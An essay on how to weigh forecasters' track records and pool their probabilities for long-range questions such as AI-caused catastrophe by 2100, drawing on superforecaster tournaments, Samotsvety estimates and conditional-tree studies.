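Multiplying the steps also assumes that the forecaster knows how each one affects the next. In *System Effects*, the political scientist Jervis (1997) argued that this is often impossible in politics, because everything is interconnected, actions have unintended consequences, and their total effect differs from the sum of the individual effects. In *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, Monteiro (2012) sums up the book as "we can never do merely one thing". For instance, a serious AI accident might lead to strict laws that make a catastrophe less likely, or it might drive development into secret military programmes that make one more likely.

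Misjudging how the parts of a forecast are connected can ruin it even when each part is reasonable. Before the 2016 American presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning and the Huffington Post gave her 98%. Both used much the same polls. Much of the difference came from how much each allowed for the possibility that the polls would be wrong in many states at once.

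Friedman introduced a symposium on Jervis's book, where Tetlock, Michael Horowitz and Richard Herrmann argued that people who think in terms of systems should push the limits on forecasting rather than accept them. They thought some events are still predictable despite system effects. They said researchers should work on questions of middling difficulty, about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because forecasters have good data on them and the interactions are manageable.

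Critics of the 2022 tournament replied that existential risk lies well outside this middle zone, because there is little relevant data, no established theory, and so many interactions over a century that small errors could make the final number meaningless. Some of Tetlock's own statements support them. He wrote in 2015 that he, Taleb and Kahneman agreed there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. *The simulation manifesto* (Lustick and Tetlock, 2021) later argued that planning for threats such as sneak attacks and pandemics requires computer simulations built on causal theories.

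The nuclear forecasts are the strongest counterevidence, because they were accurate at 25 years, long after predictability was supposed to have run out. They suggest that predictability depends on the subject as well as the horizon. Tetlock and colleagues point out that proliferation was easier to forecast at 25 years than border changes were at five, which fits Treisman's view that regular causes make long-range forecasting possible.

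It is hard to say whether an AI catastrophe falls inside the zone. By the test of probability alone, Ana's 12% puts it inside and Ben's 2% puts it outside, so they would have to settle their disagreement before they could tell whether the question was suitable for forecasting. By the tests of data and interactions, it seems to fall outside whoever is right, although some of the early steps, such as how capable AI systems become in the next few years, are probably inside. Some people argue that the forecast needn't be precise, because a risk of 10% per century would justify many of the same precautions today as a risk of 85%. That may well be true, but it helps more with deciding whether to act than with deciding whether to believe Ana or Ben.

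### Following news and modelling causes

Short-term and long-term forecasting may be different tasks. Whether a law will pass by June depends on vote counts and timetables, and a person who checks these every morning can beat someone who understands the legislature better but checks once a month. Ben can't check the news from 2100, so he would have to work out how AI systems, companies and governments will affect one another over several decades.

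Forecasting platforms may favour the first kind of work. Sempere observes that forecasters usually spend little time researching each question, partly because Metaculus's scoring encouraged them to answer many questions and partly because most are unpaid or badly paid. He also quotes the writer Dan Luu, who reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found that the relatively accurate ones understood their subject deeply and had learned from past mistakes. Those who applied a few big ideas to everything did badly, even when the ideas were correct.

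Luu's findings support trusting only some specialists. Ana's 12% deserves more trust if she has studied how AI systems fail than if she derives it from a general belief that intelligence leads to power. But knowing the causes does not guarantee an accurate forecast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on theories about advanced AI and, as Sempere notes, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

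A good causal model lets scientists assess the risk from asteroids. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and can use physics to work out what size would cause a global catastrophe. Other people can check the calculation, so nobody needs to consult the scientists' forecasting records. No comparable model exists for AI, which is why people turn to track records.

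The user can compare Ben's first forecasts with his later revisions to find out which task he is good at. If most of his lead comes from the revisions, he is mainly good at following the news. His explanations may also help, since someone who can say what change would make his answer wrong probably has some idea of the causes.

One argument for the strategy is that short-term and long-term forecasting both require people to dig into the evidence, which Luu saw as common ground between his futurists and Tetlock's best forecasters. Generalists might also be able to borrow specialists' knowledge of causes. Tetlock and colleagues propose testing whether a checklist can turn non-specialists into instant experts on nuclear proliferation, with questions such as whether a country has the technology and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If it worked, Ben could combine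 his own judgement with that knowledge. For AI catastrophe, however, specialists don't yet agree on what the checklist would contain.

### Noise, bias and reversal

Slow feedback mostly adds noise. It could erase Ben's lead at long horizons, but it gives no reason to expect Ana to overtake him. Independent errors along a chain have the same effect, and so does a difference between the tasks, unless Ben spends so much time on news that he knows less about causes than Ana does. In all these cases the user should give less weight to the gap between their records, but leaning slightly towards Ben does no harm.

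The habit of expecting little change biases forecasts in a known direction. If most forecasters share it, it won't much affect who is best, and the user should adjust everyone's forecasts towards greater change instead of looking for a different forecaster. Rare events, however, bias the ranking of forecasters, because until one happens, the ranking favours whoever gave it the lowest probability. Errors in the same direction at every step of a chain also cause bias, but the user can't know which way without knowing what the forecasters got wrong.

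A reversal requires something that helps, or at least does no harm, at short horizons but does harm at long ones. Suppose that Ben's attention to news gives him a lead over Ana of 0.01 in Brier score at one year and none at 25 years, but that, unlike her, he habitually halves the chance of change. He will still be ahead at one year, because the habit worsens his score by only 0.0006. At 25 years it worsens his score by 0.064, which puts Ana well ahead. A large change in how the world works could also cause a reversal for forecasters whose methods fitted the old conditions especially well. Taleb's argument would apply if the forecasters who are best at judging whether disasters will happen were worse at judging how bad they would be.

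Nobody has shown that any of these reversals happens to real forecasters over decades, and the nuclear experts' lead is some evidence against them. The rare-event problem, however, follows from arithmetic and certainly applies to Ana and Ben.

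## Deciding how much weight a record earns

Someone who thinks part of Ben's lead over Ana carries over to long-range forecasts still has to decide how much more weight to give his. That depends on how much of the lead is skill and how much of the skill transfers. A short formula combines the two, but nobody has measured one of its terms.

### Discounting a lead

Suppose Ben's measured accuracy is *A* standard deviations better than Ana's. Let *r* be the reliability of the scores, and let *t* be the transfer correlation, the correlation across forecasters between true skill at short horizons and true skill at long ones.

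Some of Ben's lead is luck. If 70% of the variation in scores reflects skill, the best guess is that 70% of his lead does too, or *rA*. Skill also varies less from person to person than scores do, because scores contain luck as well. Its standard deviation is √*r* times that of the scores, so measured in standard deviations of skill, Ben's expected lead is *rA*/√*r* = √*r* × *A*. Someone one unit ahead in short-term skill will on average be *t* units ahead in long-term skill, which gives

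expected long-term lead = *t* × √*r* × *A*.

The correlation of about 0.70 between seasons of the IARPA tournament suggests a reliability of about 0.7. With that reliability, a one-unit lead shrinks to 0.67 if the transfer correlation is 0.8, and to 0.17 if it is 0.2.

Reliability can be much lower than 0.7. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, ranked the tournament's ordinary forecasters, leaving out the top 2%, whom the organisers had promoted to superforecaster. The correlation between one season's ranks and the next season's was 0.38. For people who traded on a prediction market, where prices serve as probabilities, it was 0.20, perhaps because a single large bet can account for much of a trader's gains. The table applies the formula to a lead of one unit and gives the chance that Ben is the better long-term forecaster, assuming that skill and luck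 both follow a bell curve.

| Transfer correlation | Expected lead (reliability 0.7) | Chance Ben is better | Expected lead (reliability 0.38) | Chance Ben is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 74% | 0.49 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 63% | 0.31 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 55% | 0.12 | 53% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Nobody has measured the transfer correlation over decades, so the user has to try a range of values. Values from 0.2 to 0.8 seem reasonable for questions that resemble those in Ben's record. For an AI catastrophe, the range should probably extend down to zero. Even in the most favourable row, Ana has about a one in four chance of being the better long-term forecaster.

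The formula assumes a linear relation, in which every extra unit of short-term skill adds the same amount of long-term skill. That may be wrong. People who do terribly on one-year questions may reason badly about everything, while the difference between good and excellent forecasters may come mostly from how closely they follow the news. In that case, a record would be more useful for identifying people to ignore than for ranking the rest.

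It also assumes that Ana and Ben come from comparable groups. If Ana is a specialist and Ben a generalist, the user has to credit Ana with any long-term advantage specialists have that short-term scores don't capture. Tetlock's nuclear experts led the non-experts by about 0.40 standard deviations. If Ana's knowledge of AI gave her a similar advantage, Ben's one-unit lead would outweigh it only if the transfer correlation were above about 0.48. Nobody knows whether AI specialists have such an advantage.

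Finally, the luck in Ben's record has to be unrelated to his long-term skill and to which long-term answer he favours. Rare events break this assumption, so the user should calculate *A* without them.

### From skill to weights

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, weighted by how much each person should count. If Ana's and Ben's errors are independent, the pool with the smallest expected squared error gives each of them a weight inversely proportional to their own expected squared error. Ben should get a weight of 0.6 if his expected squared error is two-thirds of Ana's, and 0.9 if it is one-ninth of hers.

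A one-unit lead on short-term questions probably doesn't justify a weight near 0.9. Suppose a full unit of long-term skill halves a forecaster's expected squared error. With a reliability of 0.7, Ben's weight is 0.60 if the transfer correlation is 0.8 and 0.52 if it is 0.2. If his errors and Ana's have a 0.5 correlation, the weights rise to about 0.70 and 0.54, because a less accurate forecaster who tends to make the same mistakes adds less information.

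These small departures from one half help to explain why elaborate weights often fail to beat a simple average, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that equal weights are often hard to beat and that the best weights are particularly hard to estimate for probability forecasts with little history. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes a simple average of its members' probabilities for inflation and growth. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists equal expected accuracy among the conditions that make equal weights optimal. It treats equal expected accuracy as a plausible default assumption when records are short or forecasters come and go, and both are usually true of people who forecast AI.

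### Equal weights, performance weights and selection

Pooling research covers horizons of days to months. Within that range, choosing the right people has generally helped more than fine-tuning their weights.

The best evidence comes from the last season of the IARPA tournament. Atanasov and colleagues compared 139 superforecasters with 430 ordinary forecasters, all working in teams, on 136 questions that typically stayed open for about 12 weeks. For each group, the researchers calculated a simple average of everyone's latest forecasts and a more elaborate pool. The elaborate pool used only recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result away from 50%. The most accurate forecaster counted about 13 to 16 times as much as the median one. The table gives the scores for both methods on the doubled version of the Brier scale, where lower is better.

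| Group | Simple average | Elaborate pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 |

Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the simple average by 27%. The elaborate pool improved the ordinary forecasters' score by 11%, and only part of that gain came from the weights. Even a simple average of two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people) scored about 0.176, better than the elaborate pool of the much larger ordinary group. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, so the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from being better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

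This comparison may exaggerate the value of a record alone, because the superforecasters also worked with one another. The organisers could also be very selective, because they had thousands of forecasters and several years of results. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a reliability of 0.7 and a transfer correlation of 0.2, their expected long-term lead over the average forecaster would still be 0.4 standard deviations. Someone choosing between two people will rarely find such a large gap between their scores.

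Other studies also favour small groups with good records. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri asked whether researchers could pick such groups in advance in a large prediction contest that involved both skill and luck. Atanasov and colleagues cite this paper as showing that select groups tend to beat larger ones. Jack Soll, who helped develop the idea of a "select crowd", says in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that it is meant for choosing from perhaps 30 to 100 people.

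Performance weights have a more mixed record. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a prediction market beat the simple average of people's forecasts in both seasons of a tournament. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and corrected the calibration of the combined forecast. The advantage was largest at the start of long questions, which is mildly encouraging for longer-range forecasting, but long questions in such a tournament last months.

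*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested performance weights on forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States, using both computer models and human judgement. With one way of filling gaps in people's records, the weights made little difference to forecasts of new cases. For new deaths, they improved the models' pool and worsened the human pool, but had the opposite effect on each when the gaps were filled another way. A user whose forecasters skipped different questions could also find that the effect of weighting depends on how the gaps are filled.

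#### Measuring what each person adds

Weighting forecasters can also make the pooled forecast worse. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used forecasts of 104 current events from a public website. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions and compared several ways of pooling their answers. They tested the weights on events they had not used to calculate them. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is better and answering 50% every time earns 75.

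| Pooling method | Average score |
|---|---|
| People who improved the crowd, weighted by how much | 88.3 |
| People who improved the crowd, equal weights | 86.5 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 83.7 |
| 220 people, weighted by past scores | 80.1 |
| Everyone, weighted by past scores | 77.4 |

Weighting people by their past scores worked worse than not weighting them. Budescu and Chen had expected such weights to do worse than their own method because forecasts are highly correlated. Most people do well or badly on the same questions, so it is hard to tell from their scores who knows more. People also chose which events to forecast, which probably mattered too, since someone who picked easy ones would get a good score.

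Budescu and Chen instead measured each person's contribution to the crowd's score. They calculated the score with and without that person and averaged the difference over all the events the person had forecast. About 60% of the gain from this method came from dropping people who made the crowd worse, and the rest came from weighting the remaining people by their contributions. The contribution-weighted pool beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events.

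A contribution score rewards people for being right when most others are wrong. That makes it good at finding independent knowledge, but it also favours people who bet on one big surprise, so the user should calculate it over several separate periods.

Budescu and Chen's second study suggests that skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. It used 13 years of professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth, made about nine months ahead. Only 27% of the forecasters improved the crowd's accuracy on both quantities, 32% made it worse on both, and 41% improved it on only one. If the two skills were unrelated, that last figure would be about 50%. The forecasters were so poor at predicting growth that there may have been little skill to transfer. Still, inflation and growth are much more closely related than next year's benchmark results and an AI catastrophe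 in 2100.

Selecting too few people is risky as well. For inflation, the pool did best with the six strongest contributors, and with fewer than three it did worse than the simple average of everyone. Some forecasters started well and then got worse, so a user who kept only the early leader could have chosen one of them. A user also needs enough questions to be selective, and according to *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020), the tournament's 64 matches were too few to identify the best forecasters. Budescu and Chen's method still did about as well there as the best individuals, which suggests that a pool can benefit from records too short to show who is best.

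### Pooling 1% and 6%

The rule for combining forecasts can matter as much as the weights. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The simple average of these is 3.5%. Another way to pool them is to average their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is −4.60 for 1% and −2.75 for 6%. These average to −3.67, which converts back to a probability of 2.5%.

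| Weight on the 1% forecast | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A one-unit lead with strong transfer might justify moving from equal weights to about 0.6, which lowers the log-odds pool by 0.4 percentage points. Pooling log-odds instead of probabilities lowers the equally weighted pool by a full percentage point, so the choice of formula changes the answer more than this adjustment for the superforecasters' record.

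Which formula is right depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the user thinks one of the two views is correct but has no idea which, risks of 1% and 6% are equally likely, so the right probability is their plain average, 3.5%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both groups are reading the same evidence and each is off by some factor, because doubling a small probability changes the log-odds by about the same amount whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 3% to 6%. Disagreements about extinction often seem to be about which general view of the world is right, which favours the plain average, but forecasters' tendency to misjudge small probabilities by large factors favours log-odds.

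Averaging log-odds also gives extremely confident forecasters a great deal of influence. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 1%, the plain average with the experts' 6% would be 3%, but the log-odds average would be 0.025%. Since a short record can't distinguish between 1% and one in a million, the user should be wary of letting that difference change the result so much.

A third choice can matter even more. The elaborate pools of Atanasov and colleagues turned a pooled probability *p* into

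*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

where a value of *a* above 1 pushes the forecast away from 50%. The idea is that forecasters who each hold different pieces of evidence will be too cautious as a group. The researchers estimated *a* from earlier seasons, getting 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. Applied to the log-odds pool of 2.5%, these values would reduce it to 0.4% and 0.8%. That is a larger change than giving the superforecasters a weight of 0.9. An adjustment that improved forecasts of events a few months away could thus remove most of a long-term risk, and no outcomes exist to check whether it should. For long-term questions, it seems better to leave it out.

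### Good records, different answers

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy doesn't help when those who disagree have similar records. Most members of the forecasting group Samotsvety earned their places through strong results on public forecasting sites, and a few are also superforecasters. In 2022, eleven members gave a pooled estimate of 25% for the chance that AI systems with goals of their own would take over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe (Samotsvety, 2022). Ben's 2%, which comes from the superforecasters in that year's tournament, is less than a tenth of that. The questions differ, since a takeover might kill less than 10% of humanity, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

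A better short-term record can justify only a little extra weight on a group's long-term forecasts. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* pointed out that one of the group's members was by himself about as accurate on Metaculus as the platform's whole community, and expected the group to do much better than the community. Suppose that Samotsvety leads the superforecasters by 0.3 units. With a reliability of 0.7 and a transfer correlation of 0.5, its expected long-term lead is 0.13, which would justify a weight only slightly above one half.

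Forecasters selected for their skill can still disagree. Estimates within Samotsvety ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group removed the highest and lowest and averaged the log-odds of the rest.

#### How recruitment decides the answer

The three founders of Samotsvety invited people with strong records and "sensible comments", and added some through social connections. The group therefore included more people from effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, than if members had been chosen for accuracy alone. To check for bias, Samotsvety separately pooled the estimates of the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining, and got 14%, compared with 25% for all eleven. This implies roughly 38% for the other six, if we ignore the removal of extreme answers. The founders could have produced an estimate of either 14% or 38% from people with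 similarly good records, depending on which type of member they recruited.

The effect was specific to risk. The five members whom the movement had influenced less gave an 86% chance that AI would transform the economy and society by 2100, slightly higher than the 81% for the whole group. So they were not generally sceptical about AI progress, and a user who checked only their forecasts of AI capabilities might have missed the effect of recruitment.

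Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, warns about this problem, noting that Samotsvety is relatively bullish about how much AI will change the world, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute selected were more bearish. Anyone who defers to "good short-term forecasters" must therefore decide which ones to trust, and can pick the group that gives the answer they want.

Samotsvety's announcement also ranks sources by how much its author defers to them on AI risk. People with great judgement who have thought about the subject for a long time come first, followed by Samotsvety and then the superforecasters, though the author admits to bias in ranking Samotsvety above the superforecasters. The author gives Metaculus little weight, guessing that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters have done the equivalent of reading the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known report on AI risk.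 On this view, a good record is a reason to listen to someone only if they have also studied the question.

#### Why more people may add little

Most Samotsvety members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. This probably made them better informed, but if the report is misleading, it may have misled many of them in the same way.

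The adjustment for correlated questions also applies to people. If the errors of *n* equally accurate people have correlation *ρ*, the group is worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. If the correlation is 0.5, Samotsvety's eleven forecasters are worth 1.8 and a group of 80 is worth just under 2. Such a group can never be worth more than 2, however large it is, so two equally accurate people with unrelated errors provide at least as much information. After the first few members, the user will usually learn more by adding someone from a different background than by adding another forecaster from the same circle, even one with an excellent record.

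Shared errors also make it a mistake to give every forecaster equal weight when combining groups. Suppose Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 2% answered the same question. Averaging the log-odds of 11 people at 25% and 80 people at 2% gives 2.8%, while counting each group once gives 7.6%. The first figure is lower only because the Forecasting Research Institute recruited more people. Counting each group once is better if most errors are shared within groups, though it requires judging what counts as a separate group.

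### Choosing a method

Equal weights are the best starting point when forecasters have fewer than a few hundred reasonably independent results, have answered different questions, or have scores close enough that luck could explain the difference. They also make sense when the plausible range of transfer correlations gives weights between about 0.5 and 0.6, because weights in that range hardly change the pooled forecast. If the people within each group share their main sources of information, it is better to give equal weight to groups than to individuals.

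Screening out poor forecasters relies less on the record than ranking good ones does, because the user only has to assume that very poor short-term forecasters are unlikely to be unusually good long-term ones. Screening is a good choice when many people have answered the same questions and some do clearly worse than a simple rule such as predicting no change, or when their explanations contain basic errors, such as adding up yearly risks. The user should set the cut-off before looking at anyone's long-term forecasts, then test whether a stricter or looser one would change the result. If it would, the user should check whether the cut-off is removing one side of the disagreement.

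Keeping only the top forecasters makes sense when the pool is large, there are several seasons of results, and the long-term question is close in subject to the scored ones. Even then, averaging the forecasts of at least six or so people is safer than relying on the single best forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the risk estimates, so selecting on accuracy would have had little effect on them.

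A range is better than a single pooled number when groups with similar records give estimates that differ several-fold. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who were either sceptical or concerned about AI risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and converged very little. With equal weights, averaging the two probabilities gives about 12.6%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.8%. Reporting only one of these averages would hide both the disagreement and the choice of formula, so the user should report both groups' estimates, how each group was recruited and what the different formulas give.

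With equal weights, Ana's 12% and Ben's 2% average to 7% using probabilities and 5.0% using log-odds. If Ben's one-unit lead justifies giving him a weight of 0.52, the averages fall to 6.8% and 4.8%. If it justifies 0.60, they fall to 6.0% and 4.2%. A user who would act the same way anywhere between 4% and 7% can use any of these figures. If the decision depends on whether the risk is nearer to 2% or to 12%, the user should consider both estimates and look for evidence other than Ben's record.

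## Linking near-term questions to distant outcomes

Ben's track record is evidence about how well Ben forecasts. A user who wants evidence about AI catastrophe itself can look for near-term events whose outcomes should change the long-term forecast, regardless of who made it.

Suppose that some event A has a 30% chance of happening by 2030. A forecaster thinks that a catastrophe by 2100 has an 8% chance if A happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast today should be

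0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.1%.

In 2030, her forecast becomes 8% or 1%, depending on the outcome. She learns something decades before 2100, and the user knows in advance what she will conclude in either case.

The possible changes in her forecast, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to zero. She has a 30% chance of going up by 4.9 points and a 70% chance of going down by 2.1, which cancel out. If she expected her forecast to rise or fall on average, she should change it now. The same reasoning limits how far anyone can expect to be persuaded. If Ben's 2% is coherent, he can give at most a one in six chance that he will ever reach Ana's 12%, because otherwise his future forecasts would average more than 2%.

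Many near-term questions are easy to score, but their answers would not change the long-term forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code, describes a forecaster who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 3%. She gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would say 3% whether or not that happened. Forecasting the cyberattack well could improve her record, but she would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the outcome.

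Other questions are about events that would change the forecast a great deal but almost certainly won't happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare two events that bear on nuclear extinction. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be extremely alarming, but they put its chance below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are much likelier, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would hardly change the long-term risk. The most useful questions are about events between these two in likelihood and impact.

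This approach still requires trusting someone's long-term judgement. When A resolves, the user learns whether to use the 8% or the 1%, but not whether either number is right. The advantage is that the forecaster has stated her reasoning as separate claims, so Ana and Ben can argue about each one.

### Clusters, trees and the Evidence Ratio

The simplest way to organise such questions is a cluster, a set of early signs that informed people expect to accompany the distant outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a scenario in which rapid advances in AI severely disrupt office work by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early signs of this scenario, looking for ones that would correlate strongly with it but weakly with one another, so that three signs would provide more information than one. Several signs together are also less noisy than any one alone. However, the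 experts chose the signs by hunch, and a cluster provides no rule for how much to change the forecast if, say, two of the three appear.

A conditional tree specifies how near-term events are linked to a distant outcome. It starts with a near-term event, splits into "yes" and "no" branches, and adds questions about later events to each branch until it reaches the distant outcome. The table shows two invented trees from the same report. One starts with whether AI systems score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and the other with whether the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series. In both, the next question is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The last column combines the branches.

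| First event | Chance of fast growth | Risk with fast growth | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores above 70% | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| AI scores below 70% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Red Sox win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.1% |
| Red Sox don't win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.1% |

If both test results are equally likely, today's forecast is 7.4%. The test result will either nearly double it or cut it by four-fifths, while the baseball result will not change it.

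Several forecasters will give different numbers for the same branch. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore rate a branching event by how far it separates the average forecasts compared with how much the forecasters still disagree on each branch. If X is the distant outcome, they define

Evidence Ratio = |mean *p*(X given A) − mean *p*(X given not A)| / (*ε* + average SD).

The average SD is the mean of two standard deviations across forecasters, one for each branch, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 6%, 8% and 10% if A happens, and at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% if it doesn't. The averages are 7 points apart and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5 points, so the ratio is 7/1.25, or 5.6. If the forecasts were 1%, 8% and 15% if A happens, and 0%, 1% and 2% if it doesn't, the averages would be the same but the ratio would fall to 1.75.

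The formula leaves out the probability of A, so even a very unlikely event, such as an attack on Tokyo, could get an excellent ratio. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock tell question writers to avoid events with negligible chances, but the writers have to apply that rule separately. The ratio also rises when forecasters agree, even if they are all wrong in the same way. A user can use it to help choose between questions, but a high ratio is no reason to believe the probabilities on the branches.

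A link in a tree does not have to be causal. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of a law requiring masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to pass such a law when many people are dying, so a forecaster might expect more deaths if it passes, even though she is sure that masks save lives. Strict AI laws might likewise be associated with a higher risk of catastrophe because frightening accidents had prompted them. An observer could still treat the laws as a warning sign, but an official deciding whether to pass them needs to know how the risk would change if they took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same.

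### A trial with AI risk

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events, usually one for each of three dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the extinction risk. They also offered $1,000 for suggestions that led to the most valuable questions. A team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

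Eight superforecasters judged the 75 questions. They spent about a minute on each to make a rough first selection, then around 20 minutes on each question that remained. Seven or eight of them made careful forecasts on 13 of the new questions and on ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

#### Measuring information

For each question, the superforecasters gave the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues used these to calculate the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects her logarithmic score on the extinction question to improve once she knows the answer to the near-term one. Someone who gives an event probability *p*, and is right to do so, should expect a penalty on that score of

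*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

The value of information is her expected penalty today minus her average expected penalty after the near-term question resolves. For event A at the start of this section, the expected penalty is *H*(0.031) = 0.138 today. Afterwards it will be *H*(0.08) = 0.279 with a 30% chance or *H*(0.01) = 0.056 with a 70% chance, for an average of 0.123. Learning whether A happens lowers her expected penalty by about 0.015 on average, or 11%.

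The percentage is more useful because someone who is already nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove. A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a million can give at most a one in a thousand chance of ever raising it to 0.1%. Even an excellent question would look worthless to her unless the researchers accounted for this.

By this measure, the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same year. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two kinds of question were equally informative. Among questions resolving later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

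The platforms' popular questions were fairly easy to beat, because they weren't meant to identify signs of extinction and people often answer questions just because they find them interesting. The superforecasters found two of the popular questions, about a robot football contest and chess played by language models, almost completely uninformative.

The table gives the share of uncertainty that the answers to some of the questions would remove, for the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 experts worried about AI risk. In the table, an aligned AI system is one that reliably does what its developers intend.

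| Question | Year | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from the main current type of AI doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
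| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a demanding test of human-like conversation (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The nine-fold advantage reflects only the superforecasters' judgement. The worried experts found one of the platform questions, on whether AI will match human intelligence by 2040, more informative than most of the new ones. They also found later questions far more informative than early ones. Questions resolving in 2030 removed an average of 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070.

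#### How far to trust the ratings

Single respondents account for some of the highest ratings. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of banking, voting and so on by 2030, but said that this outcome would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For him, the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven respondents must have averaged only about 0.5%, which would put the question well below the one about pathogens. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because one person in a small sample may represent a wider group with the same view. That is reasonable, but it means the table doesn't necessarily show a consensus about which events to watch.

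Forecasters also found the task difficult. Some initially gave numbers that implied a greater chance of the event and extinction both happening than of extinction happening at all. The survey software flagged these errors and prompted forecasters to revise their answers, but it couldn't detect careless answers that were logically consistent.

The superforecasters' estimates also changed for reasons outside the tree. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25% in July 2023 and 0.94% in early 2024, when seven of them answered a follow-up survey. The average rose because two people had raised their estimates about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may explain the increase. In the same follow-up, the forecasters judged that their risk estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four top questions resolved badly and fall by about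 70% if none did. These projected changes are hard to take literally because the starting estimate nearly quadrupled in a few months.

The main limitation is that nobody has checked the ratings against outcomes. The value of information measures how much forecasters expect to learn, and they may be wrong about that. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people for new estimates once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. If they do, it will show that they understand their own beliefs, but not that the event really was a sign of extinction, because they could update as predicted and still be wrong about what the event implies.

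A better test would use a domain where the outcome is known sooner. The institute has run a similar experiment on baseball games, where researchers can find out within hours whether the events thought to be informative helped to predict the result. A success there would show that people can pick informative questions about a familiar game with plentiful data, but it would still be uncertain whether they can do so for AI.

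### Why near-term questions left most of the disagreement

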